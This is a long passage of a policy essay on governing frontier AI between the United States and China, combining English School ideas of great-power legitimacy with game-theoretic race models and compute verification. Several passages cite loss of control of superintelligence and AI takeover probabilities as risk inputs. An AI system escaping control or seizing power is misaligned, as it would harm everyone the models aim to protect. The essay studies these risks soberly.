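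Alexander Astrov, in an essay for E-International Relations, traces the word "management" to Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary, who used it to describe how the victors over Napoleon worked at the Congress of Vienna. Castlereagh recommended treating the smaller states respectfully as a body and getting a sort of approval from them for what the great powers were determined to do anyway. The great powers could thus keep control "without openly assuming authority to their exclusion." Astrov also sees a confusion in Bull's account, in which management among great powers looks much like the balance of power, while management of weak states looks much like the rule of the strong.

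Legitimacy would separate great-power management from plain power, and Bull named several conditions for it. A large enough part of international society must accept the role. To keep that acceptance, the great powers should avoid spelling out their full privileges, because doing so would offend other states, and should not cause conspicuous disorder. They also have to meet some demands for a fairer world and bring rising regional powers into the arrangement. By 1980 Bull doubted that the superpowers were doing this, and he asked in the title of an essay whether they had become "the great irresponsibles".

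States cannot always follow the first piece of advice. The UN Charter does spell out a privilege, the veto of the five permanent members. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (Bisley 2012) describes the dispute over the veto in 1945, when the organisation was being founded on the principle that sovereign states are equal. Smaller states accepted the veto because the alternative was an organisation without the great powers. Their consent was real but grudging, and an AI authority that gave two states a veto would probably have to rely on similar consent from the others.

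Shunji Cui and Buzan (2016), in *Great power management in international society*, traced great power management from the eighteenth century to the present and found that its functions keep changing, along with the legitimacy it depends on. The main task was once to keep the military balance, but great powers now also face threats that no army can stop, such as epidemics. Cui and Buzan (2019), in *Securitization and the Merger of Great Power Management and Global Governance*, use the response to the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a model. Great powers quickly supplied resources and sent soldiers, international organisations coordinated the effort and made it legitimate, and private groups provided specialist knowledge and staff. Cui and Buzan conclude that great powers can earn respect as responsible powers by working this way, and they suggest the same approach for other threats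 that all states share.

Frontier AI fits part of this model, since companies hold most of the expertise and an international body could give legitimacy to the great powers' work. But neither Washington nor Beijing was the source of Ebola, and neither gave the other an advantage by sending help. With AI, the proposed managers are also building the systems that everyone else wants managed, and they could lose an advantage by holding back.

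Management by a great power turns into domination by degrees. Bull distinguished three ways a great power can treat the weaker states around it. Under primacy, they accept its leadership without force or the threat of it. A hegemon uses force occasionally and somewhat reluctantly, while a dominant power uses it habitually and ignores its neighbours' sovereignty. In AI, a great power might achieve much the same without soldiers, by cutting a country off from chips or models until it obeys, so Bull's categories would need some adjusting to cover this kind of coercion.

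### An order run by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China meet Bull's material conditions, although China is behind in AI. Two powers with a common interest in avoiding disaster could do much of what he described, and the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 at least gives them a place to begin. Without an authority above them, they could warn each other of incidents, keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and each supervise their own companies.

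Other states would judge such an order mainly by whether its rules also bound the two states that wrote them. If Washington and Beijing limited their own most dangerous training runs, let outside experts see evidence that they had done so, and helped poorer countries to use safe systems, many governments would probably accept their leadership, even without an equal vote. If they instead forbade everyone else to build frontier AI while both carried on, that would be a condominium in the worst sense, and excluded states would have good reason to evade it. States without nuclear weapons make a similar complaint about unequal obligations under the non-proliferation treaty. The middle powers that asked for a UN institution in September have already made clear that they want to help write the rules.

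Jason Ralph's chapter in the volume that Murray edited describes two sources of legitimacy that compete here: the number of states that support a decision and the ability to get results. A bargain between the two AI powers would be strong on results but have few states behind it, and a General Assembly vote would be the reverse. Ian Clark, another member of the School, warned of a related danger. Great powers base their joint rule on consent among themselves, which makes them almost a sovereign over the other states. On this view, agreement between Washington and Beijing would make their rule stable without making it legitimate.

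The two governments may also disagree about what responsibility means. *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* divides the question into who is responsible, to whom, for what and why. An American administration may feel responsible to its voters for staying ahead, while smaller states expect it to answer to them for accidents. Friedmann (2014) observes that talk of "responsible" great powers has returned mainly in response to rising states whose fit with the liberal order is in doubt. Beijing could reasonably suspect that "responsible" means complying with standards that others set.

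Doubts about whether China is America's equal need not prevent great power management. *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* (2017) argues that perceptions of who was a great power were quite fluid even in the supposed golden age of such management. However, a nineteenth-century minister spoke for his country's army, while the American and Chinese governments would have to speak for private laboratories whose work they may only partly understand.

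### Joining a society that others founded

Every society of states has outsiders, and the School's main account of them is historical. In *The Expansion of International Society* (1984), Bull and Adam Watson described how a society that began in Europe spread to the rest of the world. According to E-International Relations' summary of the standard version, only Europeans exchanged permanent diplomatic missions, developed a body of law between states and deliberately kept a balance of power. Critics call this account Eurocentric, partly because it makes other peoples look like latecomers to a European achievement.

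For much of the nineteenth century, European states accepted others as equals only if they met a "standard of civilisation", which included having courts that Europeans trusted and protecting foreigners' property. Europeans judged who met it. After the Opium Wars they imposed treaties on China that denied it equal standing, and the last of the major Western powers gave up their privileges only during the Second World War. Imperial China had itself treated its neighbours as tributaries. Japan rewrote its laws on European lines, negotiated an end to its own unequal treaties and then imposed similar terms on China, so being accepted as an equal did not make it gentler towards outsiders.

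The peoples Europe had excluded rarely rejected all the rules. Anti-colonial movements took up sovereignty and equality, which Europeans had kept largely to themselves, and used them against the empires. Bull called this the revolt against the West, and its demands included independence, racial equality and economic justice. Buzan (2010) similarly argues that institutions in general usually change slowly but do change when states contest them.

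Countries can resent the rule-makers long after the original injury. The Center for Strategic Translation's *China and the international system in the context of the great changes* presents a Chinese scholar, Wei, who denies that the Western order has any natural claim to be universal. Wei still describes China and the international system as evolving together, and says China seeks a fair position within it. If American and British experts drafted an AI treaty that China could only sign or refuse, it would revive an old grievance, however sensible its clauses. Safety certificates could cause similar resentment elsewhere if a few countries designed the tests and everyone else had to pass them to trade. The certificates would be easier to defend than the old standard of civilisation if they measured real dangers and American and Chinese models had to pass first.

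The School has produced very little about AI. The main treatment is a chapter of about eight pages in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* by Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), who argue that AI spreads along older lines of trust and hostility and forms what they call AI communities. The United States seeks cooperation limited to its allies, China and Russia build their own arrangements, and most other countries stand between them, rather like the non-aligned states of the Cold War. Rivals also compete for influence in the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. Ndzendze and Marwala add that technology companies gain leverage by moving between these communities and playing governments off against each other, which they consider a major challenge for the School.

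Their chapter usefully describes how outsiders arise, but it offers little evidence that shared identity, rather than plain security interest, decides who cooperates. It also does not discuss whether rivals could jointly restrain frontier systems. Turbov (2026), a more recent essay in *Beyond the AI arms race*, comes from outside the School but is close to its pluralist wing. Turbov sees governments working on shared problems through many forums without demanding that everyone regulate alike. That is encouraging for cooperation on applications of AI, but it does not address who would limit the leading laboratories.

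### Do the rules change what states do?

Realists doubt that any of this constrains a strong state when it matters. In *A Realist critique of the English School*, Copeland (2003) supports this view with one argument about evidence and another about fear.

The School's central claim is that a society of states produces more cooperation. Copeland argues that to test this, scholars would have to measure how strongly leaders believe in common rules and see whether they cooperate more when they believe more strongly. The School's historians have seldom searched diplomatic records for evidence of these beliefs. They usually infer a society from treaties, institutions and friendly statements, which are themselves forms of cooperation. This reasoning is circular, because when cooperation falls, they can always say that the society has weakened. Copeland would be convinced by documents showing that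 leaders understood a norm and followed it even when doing so reduced their country's power or security. He doubts there are many such cases among great powers.

Copeland's second complaint is that the School neglects how anarchy affects even well-meaning governments. They cannot be sure of one another's current intentions, still less those of future leaders. So they worry that a partner will cheat, or that an honest partner will gain more from cooperating and later use the added strength against them. Copeland noted that, by Bull and Watson's own account, European international society was at its most universal in a period that included two world wars. He attributed the superpowers' restraint in the 1970s to the certainty that each could destroy the other. In his view, small states can rely on norms because great powers often protect them, but great powers have no such protection.

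Some of this criticism is aimed at a position Bull did not hold. Copeland says the School usually places the Soviet Union outside international society, but Bull used the Cold War to show that a society can survive deep hostility. Nor did Bull claim that rules override interests. He thought states keep rules largely because of common interests, and he treated the balance of power as a condition of everything else. Tim Dunne, quoted in E-International Relations' *English School and Constructivism*, grants that the School shares arguments with realism but insists that it is "not reducible to it".

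The best reply is that rules not only restrain states that would otherwise attack but also define what counts as a state, a border, a treaty or an act of aggression. Governments need those ideas before they can work out their interests. A leader who fears that a rival will cheat, for example, already has a shared idea of what cheating would be. Copeland's test misses this effect because it counts only cases where a state follows a norm against its interest.

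The kind of evidence he asked for exists, though scholars outside the School gathered most of it. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues from American records that moral revulsion and fear of condemnation helped to keep presidents from using nuclear weapons, including in Vietnam, where the enemy had none. Fear of a wider war also played a part, so the case does not fully separate norms from power, but it makes it hard to believe that norms had no effect.

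Copeland's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. The rules Bull admired grew through repetition, as governments received thousands of ambassadors. Limits on frontier AI have no such history, and the important decisions are few and mostly secret. Habit and reputation could still support everyday practices, such as reporting accidents or answering a rival's urgent call. But before giving up a training run they thought decisive, American or Chinese leaders would want to know what they would gain by stopping and how they could tell that the other side had stopped too.

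## When does restraint serve a state's own interest?

A government deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to make the same guess in return. Game theorists study such decisions mathematically, working out what each side gets from every combination of choices and which combinations are stable. A combination is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement that no outside power enforces has to be stable in this sense, or one of the parties will gain by breaking it.

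### One race, three games

Suppose two equally matched states each choose, once, whether to race towards a far more powerful AI system or to hold back. Winning safely is worth 100 to a state. Losing is worth 20, because the loser still enjoys some of the benefits but has to live with a stronger rival. If both hold back, each gets 50. A catastrophe costs both of them 100, whoever caused it. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if both race and q the chance if only one does. We can expect p to be higher, because a state with a rival close behind has less time for safety. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are enough to work out four payoffs:

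- A lone racer wins unless catastrophe strikes, so it expects 100(1 − q) − 100q, which is 100 − 200q.
- Two states that both hold back get 50 each.
- Two racers each have an even chance of winning, worth 60 on average, so each expects 60(1 − p) − 100p, which is 60 − 160p.
- A state that holds back alone loses the race and also suffers any catastrophe its rival causes. It expects 20(1 − q) − 100q, which is 20 − 120q.

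Different values of p and q put the states in different games.

| Game | p | q | Lone racer | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.3 | 0.1 | 80 | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Stag hunt | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 50 | −4 | −16 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 50 | −20 | −4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 12 instead of 8 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 12 each, although each would get 50 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each state gains by breaking its own. A shared authority would have to change the payoffs, which it couldn't do just by convening the two states. It would need to penalize a lone racer by more than 30 or give benefits of similar value only to states that hold back.

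In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Similarly, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 50 instead of 40. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the authority's job is to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. At these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 55 per cent sure that its rival will. A verifying body could provide that confidence without punishing anyone.

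In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A mutual race is now so dangerous that a state would rather lose (−4) than join it (−20), but if its rival holds back, it would still rather race. In each stable outcome, one state races and the other holds back, and each wants to be the racer. Both therefore have a reason to commit early to racing, for example by vowing never to slow down, but if both do, they get the worst result. A penalty of little more than 10 on a lone racer would make mutual restraint stable, so the authority could be weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma. But it would have to make the penalty credible before either state committed itself.

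More generally, a state does better by racing against a restrained rival whenever q is below 0.25, and by racing against another racer whenever p is below 0.25 + 0.75q. If both p and q are above these limits, each state does best by holding back whatever its rival does, and the states hardly need an authority. If p is below about 0.06, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate.

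Restraint is thus self-enforcing only if racing alone is dangerous enough. Many warnings about AI races are about haste, which mainly makes a mutual race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, argues that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for research on controlling AI, and would encourage secrecy. If these effects raise the danger of a mutual race (p) but leave the danger of racing alone (q) low, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. It becomes a stag hunt only if a state racing alone would also have good reason to fear what it was building, or how others would respond.

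### What the models of AI races assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each of which can skimp on safety to go faster. Much later work starts from this model. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, it can also grow when teams know more about one another. Because the teams can choose how carefully to race but cannot agree to stop, the model explains how competition erodes safety better than whether states would accept a limit.

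A model from the research organisation RAND does include that choice. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two identical countries that either develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them will reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to reach it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

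(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, and the right side is the harm it brings on itself. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, although mutual acceleration remains stable too. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at one quarter, the dividing line is c = 20. Abraham and colleagues assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival has accelerated can therefore join in at no extra risk, so the game can never be chicken. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and it matters because in chicken a state might hold back to avoid making things worse.

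Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what advocates of racing already believe. They assume that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A race would then bring three dangers:

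- Rivals that expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it succeeded.
- The builders might lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army.
- If they kept control, the few people in command might use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives this game only if the column player's number comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is only 12 per cent sure that its rival will too, which fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to express how dangerous they think a race is. In the stag hunt worked out above, a state must be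 55 per cent sure, so the kind of game matters less here than how tempting it is to race alone.

Real states can also change course during a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable system is ahead of that knowledge. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and racing is no longer stable at high risk. Faster progress on safety also favours restraint, so an authority could help by funding safety research as well as by policing. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root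 (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### When self-interest would support a moratorium

The most direct attempt to find those conditions comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their model has a leader and a follower, each of which either races or pauses. Five quantities decide the outcome:

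- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- s is the chance that a state which races and wins avoids catastrophe. The model sets it at 0.85, while a state that pauses runs no risk of its own.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes the leader's victory less certain.
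- P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It is one half if they are level and rises with the leader's advantage.

A state that races while the other pauses gains a boost, B, equal to (1 − s)/σ. A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it. The follower is more tempted, so its condition decides:

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

The leader's condition is the same with 1 − P in place of P, which makes it easier to meet. If the states are level, the mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome once each would pause even against a racing rival, which requires

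C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

In the harshest case that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If the states are level, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From about 8.9 times, it is the only stable outcome. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt, and below 1.6 they race. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the first threshold rises to about 2.8, and it never goes above 4.2, however large the lead. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With W at 0.7 and the states level, the first threshold falls to about 0.8.

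These conditions are not very demanding for a government that expects loss of control to mean extinction. They also depend less than one might expect on the assumed 15 per cent risk. If a race carried a 5 per cent risk instead, the threshold for level states would rise only from 1.6 to about 2.9, because a state in this model gains speed only by giving up safety, so a less reckless race is also slower. A real government could speed up by buying more chips, which would increase the temptation to race without adding as much danger.

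### Leaders who disagree about the danger

Governments act on their own beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs may differ. Suppose one state thinks it is in the stag hunt from the table, while the other thinks the risks are those of the prisoner's dilemma. The sceptical state races whatever the other does. The worried state foresees this and races too, because racing gives it −4 and holding back gives it −16. If the worried state instead believes it is playing chicken, it gives way and lets the sceptic race alone. Sceptical states can therefore benefit from other states' caution, which gives a worried government a reason to hide its fear. Abraham and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that both countries have the same view of the risks.

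There is little evidence about what leaders believe, and much of it concerns people who run companies. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a mid-2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero. The post argues that even small probabilities can turn the race into a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The arithmetic is sound, but governments routinely tolerate small chances of enormous losses, so probably few leaders would weigh the risk this way.

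Governments have given mixed signals about how seriously they take the danger. Roussel and colleagues see rising concern, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of their evidence dates from before 2026, and they concede that competition still dominates. The LessWrong post mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control", though its author is unsure what to make of it. In Washington, the science adviser's reply to the Security Council in September suggests that the White House either doubts the danger or fears a global authority more.

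Experts also disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some governments could find that figure alarming while others dismiss it. A convening body could narrow the disagreement without taking much sovereignty from any state, if governments trusted its scientists. Until they do, the least worried state may decide for everyone, a problem that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the "unilateralist's curse".

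### Being ahead and being behind

The worked example also assumed two equal states. If one state is ahead, the models differ on which state will refuse an agreement, because they define restraint differently.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause still compete, but both work with maximum safety and the leader keeps its better chance of winning. The leader is therefore content to pause, while the follower is tempted to race past it. When the lead is large enough to give the leader a 95 per cent chance of winning, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

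Aarne and Petrie, by contrast, assume that an agreement preserves the present balance of power, and propose to enforce it with chips that can prove how their owners use them. Let U be the value of winning relative to cooperating, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that a state wins if it breaks the agreement first. Cooperation is stable when U × (1 − d) × w is below 1. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, states will keep the agreement unless they expect breaking it first to give them at least a 74 per cent chance of winning.

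By the same formula, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would not sign, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. Aarne and Petrie think such a leader might still join under plausible conditions. Either the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17 per cent, or the follower would have to offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader.

Beijing therefore has reason to reject a pause that would preserve the American lead, and Washington has reason to reject one that would let China catch up. Washington's problem is hard to avoid in the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a follower always races and the leader stops at some distance ahead and waits until either its rival or safety research has caught up. An American president would find it difficult to defend waiting, even if it were the best course.

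Followers may also take more risks than their payoffs justify. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but also increased the chooser's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose unsafe development partly because they feared falling behind and were responding to their opponents, not only because they liked risk. The experiment is weak evidence about China or the United States, because the participants were not governments and each person's unsafe choices endangered only themselves. Still, it suggests that a follower's fear could undermine an agreement even when the payoffs favour it.

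### Gains relative to a rival

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realists such as Copeland think states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival.

A small concern of this sort is enough to turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state subtracts a fifth of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 50 − 10, or 40, while racing alone is worth 40 + 3.2, or 43.2, because the rival's payoff of −16 now counts in the racer's favour. The game changes once the fraction subtracted passes about 15 per cent. Above that level, an authority that offered only assurance would fail, and it would need penalties or rewards as well.

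Few governments can care only about how they fare relative to a rival when the danger is extinction, because a government that did would be indifferent to a catastrophe that destroyed both countries equally. Concern about relative gains is probably strongest when leaders think a catastrophe is unlikely and expect AI to shift the balance of military power. It would weaken if they came to believe that both sides might lose everything.

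The models deal with this only indirectly. Roussel and colleagues include it through the winner's advantage, since a loser who shares in the benefits has less to fear. Aarne and Petrie make the value of winning depend on a state's ambition. A state content with its present position would value winning little more than cooperation, but one that wanted as much of the world's resources as possible might value winning two to ten times as highly as cooperation. A state that valued winning twice as highly, and faced a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, would break the agreement if it had a better than 56 per cent chance of winning. An agreement may therefore have to spread military and economic benefits so that neither side worries about its position, which is harder than making both sides better off.

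### Who decides for the state?

In a payoff table, the United States is one player, but no single person or office receives its payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the party in power also plays an electoral game, with a presidential election every four years. A president who pauses may lose votes for falling behind and get no credit for preventing a disaster. In RAND's model, governments direct their countries' developers, but private companies build most frontier systems. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

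A race to superintelligence that is bad for a country might still attract its leaders. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the concentration of power, the few people who controlled a superintelligence might gain from a race that left most of their fellow citizens worse off. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the more speculative suggestion that a leader might race in the hope that superintelligence would save him from ageing and death.

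Governments must also believe that their rivals are rational. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium in their model ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both stable. Public promises to win whatever happens may please voters, but they make it harder for rivals to believe that restraint would be returned.

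### The case for racing

Advocates of racing can accept that AI is dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman set out how. Suppose Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which Washington considers equally bad. Building is then the safer choice for the United States, even though it endangers everyone. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it, which makes winning look even more valuable. If the risk of losing control is low enough, a state that expects to win may prefer a race to any agreement.

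This argument is strong if the 20 per cent is fixed, but that figure depends partly on what Washington does. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same reasoning would favour restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. China can make the same calculation about the United States. If both governments build because each fears the other, the 10 per cent risk no longer applies, since it assumes a careful project with no competitor.

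Katzke and Futerman reply to Aschenbrenner by examining the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If it would let its owner disarm everyone else, nuclear-armed rivals have reason to steal it or attack the project. If it would improve military power only gradually, others have time to keep up, and there is much less to win. This is a good answer, but it does not by itself prove that mutual restraint is stable, because the threat of attack deters a state racing alone only if its rivals discover the project in time. Katzke and Futerman think they would, because today's frontier systems need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, but they admit that control would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far less compute.

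## Once states have agreed, what stops them from cheating?

An agreement can benefit two governments and still tempt each of them to cheat by breaking it in secret while remaining a member. A state that withdraws openly at least gives the others notice. No court above states can punish a cheat, but the other members can, by giving up their own restraint. That threat works better the sooner they find out and the less the cheat can achieve before they do.

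### How the future can enforce a promise

The games in the previous section gave each state a single choice. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can base each choice on what the other side did last time. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that this "shadow of the future" helps rivals cooperate, as do a large shared stake and a small number of players. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both a large shared stake and few players.

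Suppose two states face the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year. Each gets 50 if both hold back and 12 if both race, while a lone racer gets 80. Both hold back until one discovers that the other has raced, and from then on both race for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a state puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. If the other side discovers cheating after k rounds, the cheat collects 80 in each of those rounds and 12 in every later one. Honesty pays at least as well when

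50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + 12δ^k/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (80 − 50)/(80 − 12) ≈ 0.44.

If cheating takes one round to discover, a government with a discount factor of 0.44 will still comply, even though it values next year at less than half of this one. The required discount factor rises to about 0.76 if discovery takes three rounds and about 0.92 if it takes ten. Quick detection can make up for impatience, which matters because leaders may think in shorter terms than their states do. For example, a president with two years left in office may care little about a punishment that arrives in the third year.

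The threat to race in response also has to be believable. It is believable in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that finds its rival racing gets 12 by racing too and only 8 by holding back. In the game of chicken, where a mutual race is far more dangerous, the deceived state would get −20 by racing and −4 by giving way, so a cheat could reasonably expect it to give way. Fear of catastrophe may therefore lead states to an agreement but also make the threat that sustains it less believable.

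All of this assumes there is always another round in which to punish cheating. A member could end the game with a breakout, moving beyond the agreed limits too quickly for the others to respond. Suppose a breakout has a chance w of permanent victory, which gives the cheat 80 in every later round, and otherwise leads to a race worth 12 a round. To a very patient state, breaking out is worth about 80w + 12(1 − w) a round, which exceeds the 50 it gets from complying once w passes 0.56. Greater patience doesn't help, because a more patient state also places more value on a permanent victory. This is the Foole's best case for cheating. To prevent a breakout, the other members would have to discover the preparations in time to act.

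### Inspections that reassure and inspections that expose

Governments could make detection almost certain by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. In its model, one state might arm, while another watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. For a deal to hold, inspections must be likely enough to expose cheating that the first state doesn't try it. But they must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

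If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. When each gain in reassurance requires a state to reveal a lot about its vulnerabilities, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they arm instead.

States can avoid this trade-off when they can monitor one another without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily observe. They failed to limit air forces, because factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have tracked what they were building. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and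 France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

Iraq faced the same dilemma and suffered more for it. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. It did so because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. A government that refuses to open an AI laboratory may likewise be hiding something other than a violation.

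The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. These cases support Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but three settings cannot establish how often secrecy, rather than hostility, prevented an agreement.

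Big data centres are hard to hide, so states could probably limit their number and size with little more than satellites. But the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model, so states would need inspectors or instruments inside a data centre to enforce rules about what it may compute. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states would like to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

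Those inspectors could learn valuable secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring developers to submit all the code for training runs on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can look for prohibited new methods. Inspectors might also review the training data. This would reassure a rival, but much of a leading laboratory's advantage lies in its code and data. Unlike an inspector who learns a missile's location by visiting its silo, one who reads training code may learn how to build the system. The leader has more of these secrets to lose, but a more closed state has other reasons to keep foreigners out. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most threatening where the government conceals most of its affairs.

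The missile treaty suggests one remedy, which is to let inspectors answer only one question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the state has complied. This is a good reason to have a shared verifying body rather than have the United States and China inspect each other. This arrangement works only if both governments trust the body to be impartial and competent.

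### What inspectors can learn about compute

Compute is the most promising thing to verify, because training a frontier system takes many chips and few companies supply them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks for inspectors: monitoring the chips that states have declared, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

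Checking what declared chips are doing is the easiest task to guarantee, though doing so has drawbacks. Cameras, on-site inspectors and measurements of power and network traffic can give evidence of how the chips are being used, and inspectors can rerun part of a declared training run to check that the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the power cut off. The second task, tracking chips, is easier because only three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. If tracking failed completely, governments could in principle halt production.

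Hidden chips are the weak point in enforcing an agreement, because computing sites quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size by the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match its computing power.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
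| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

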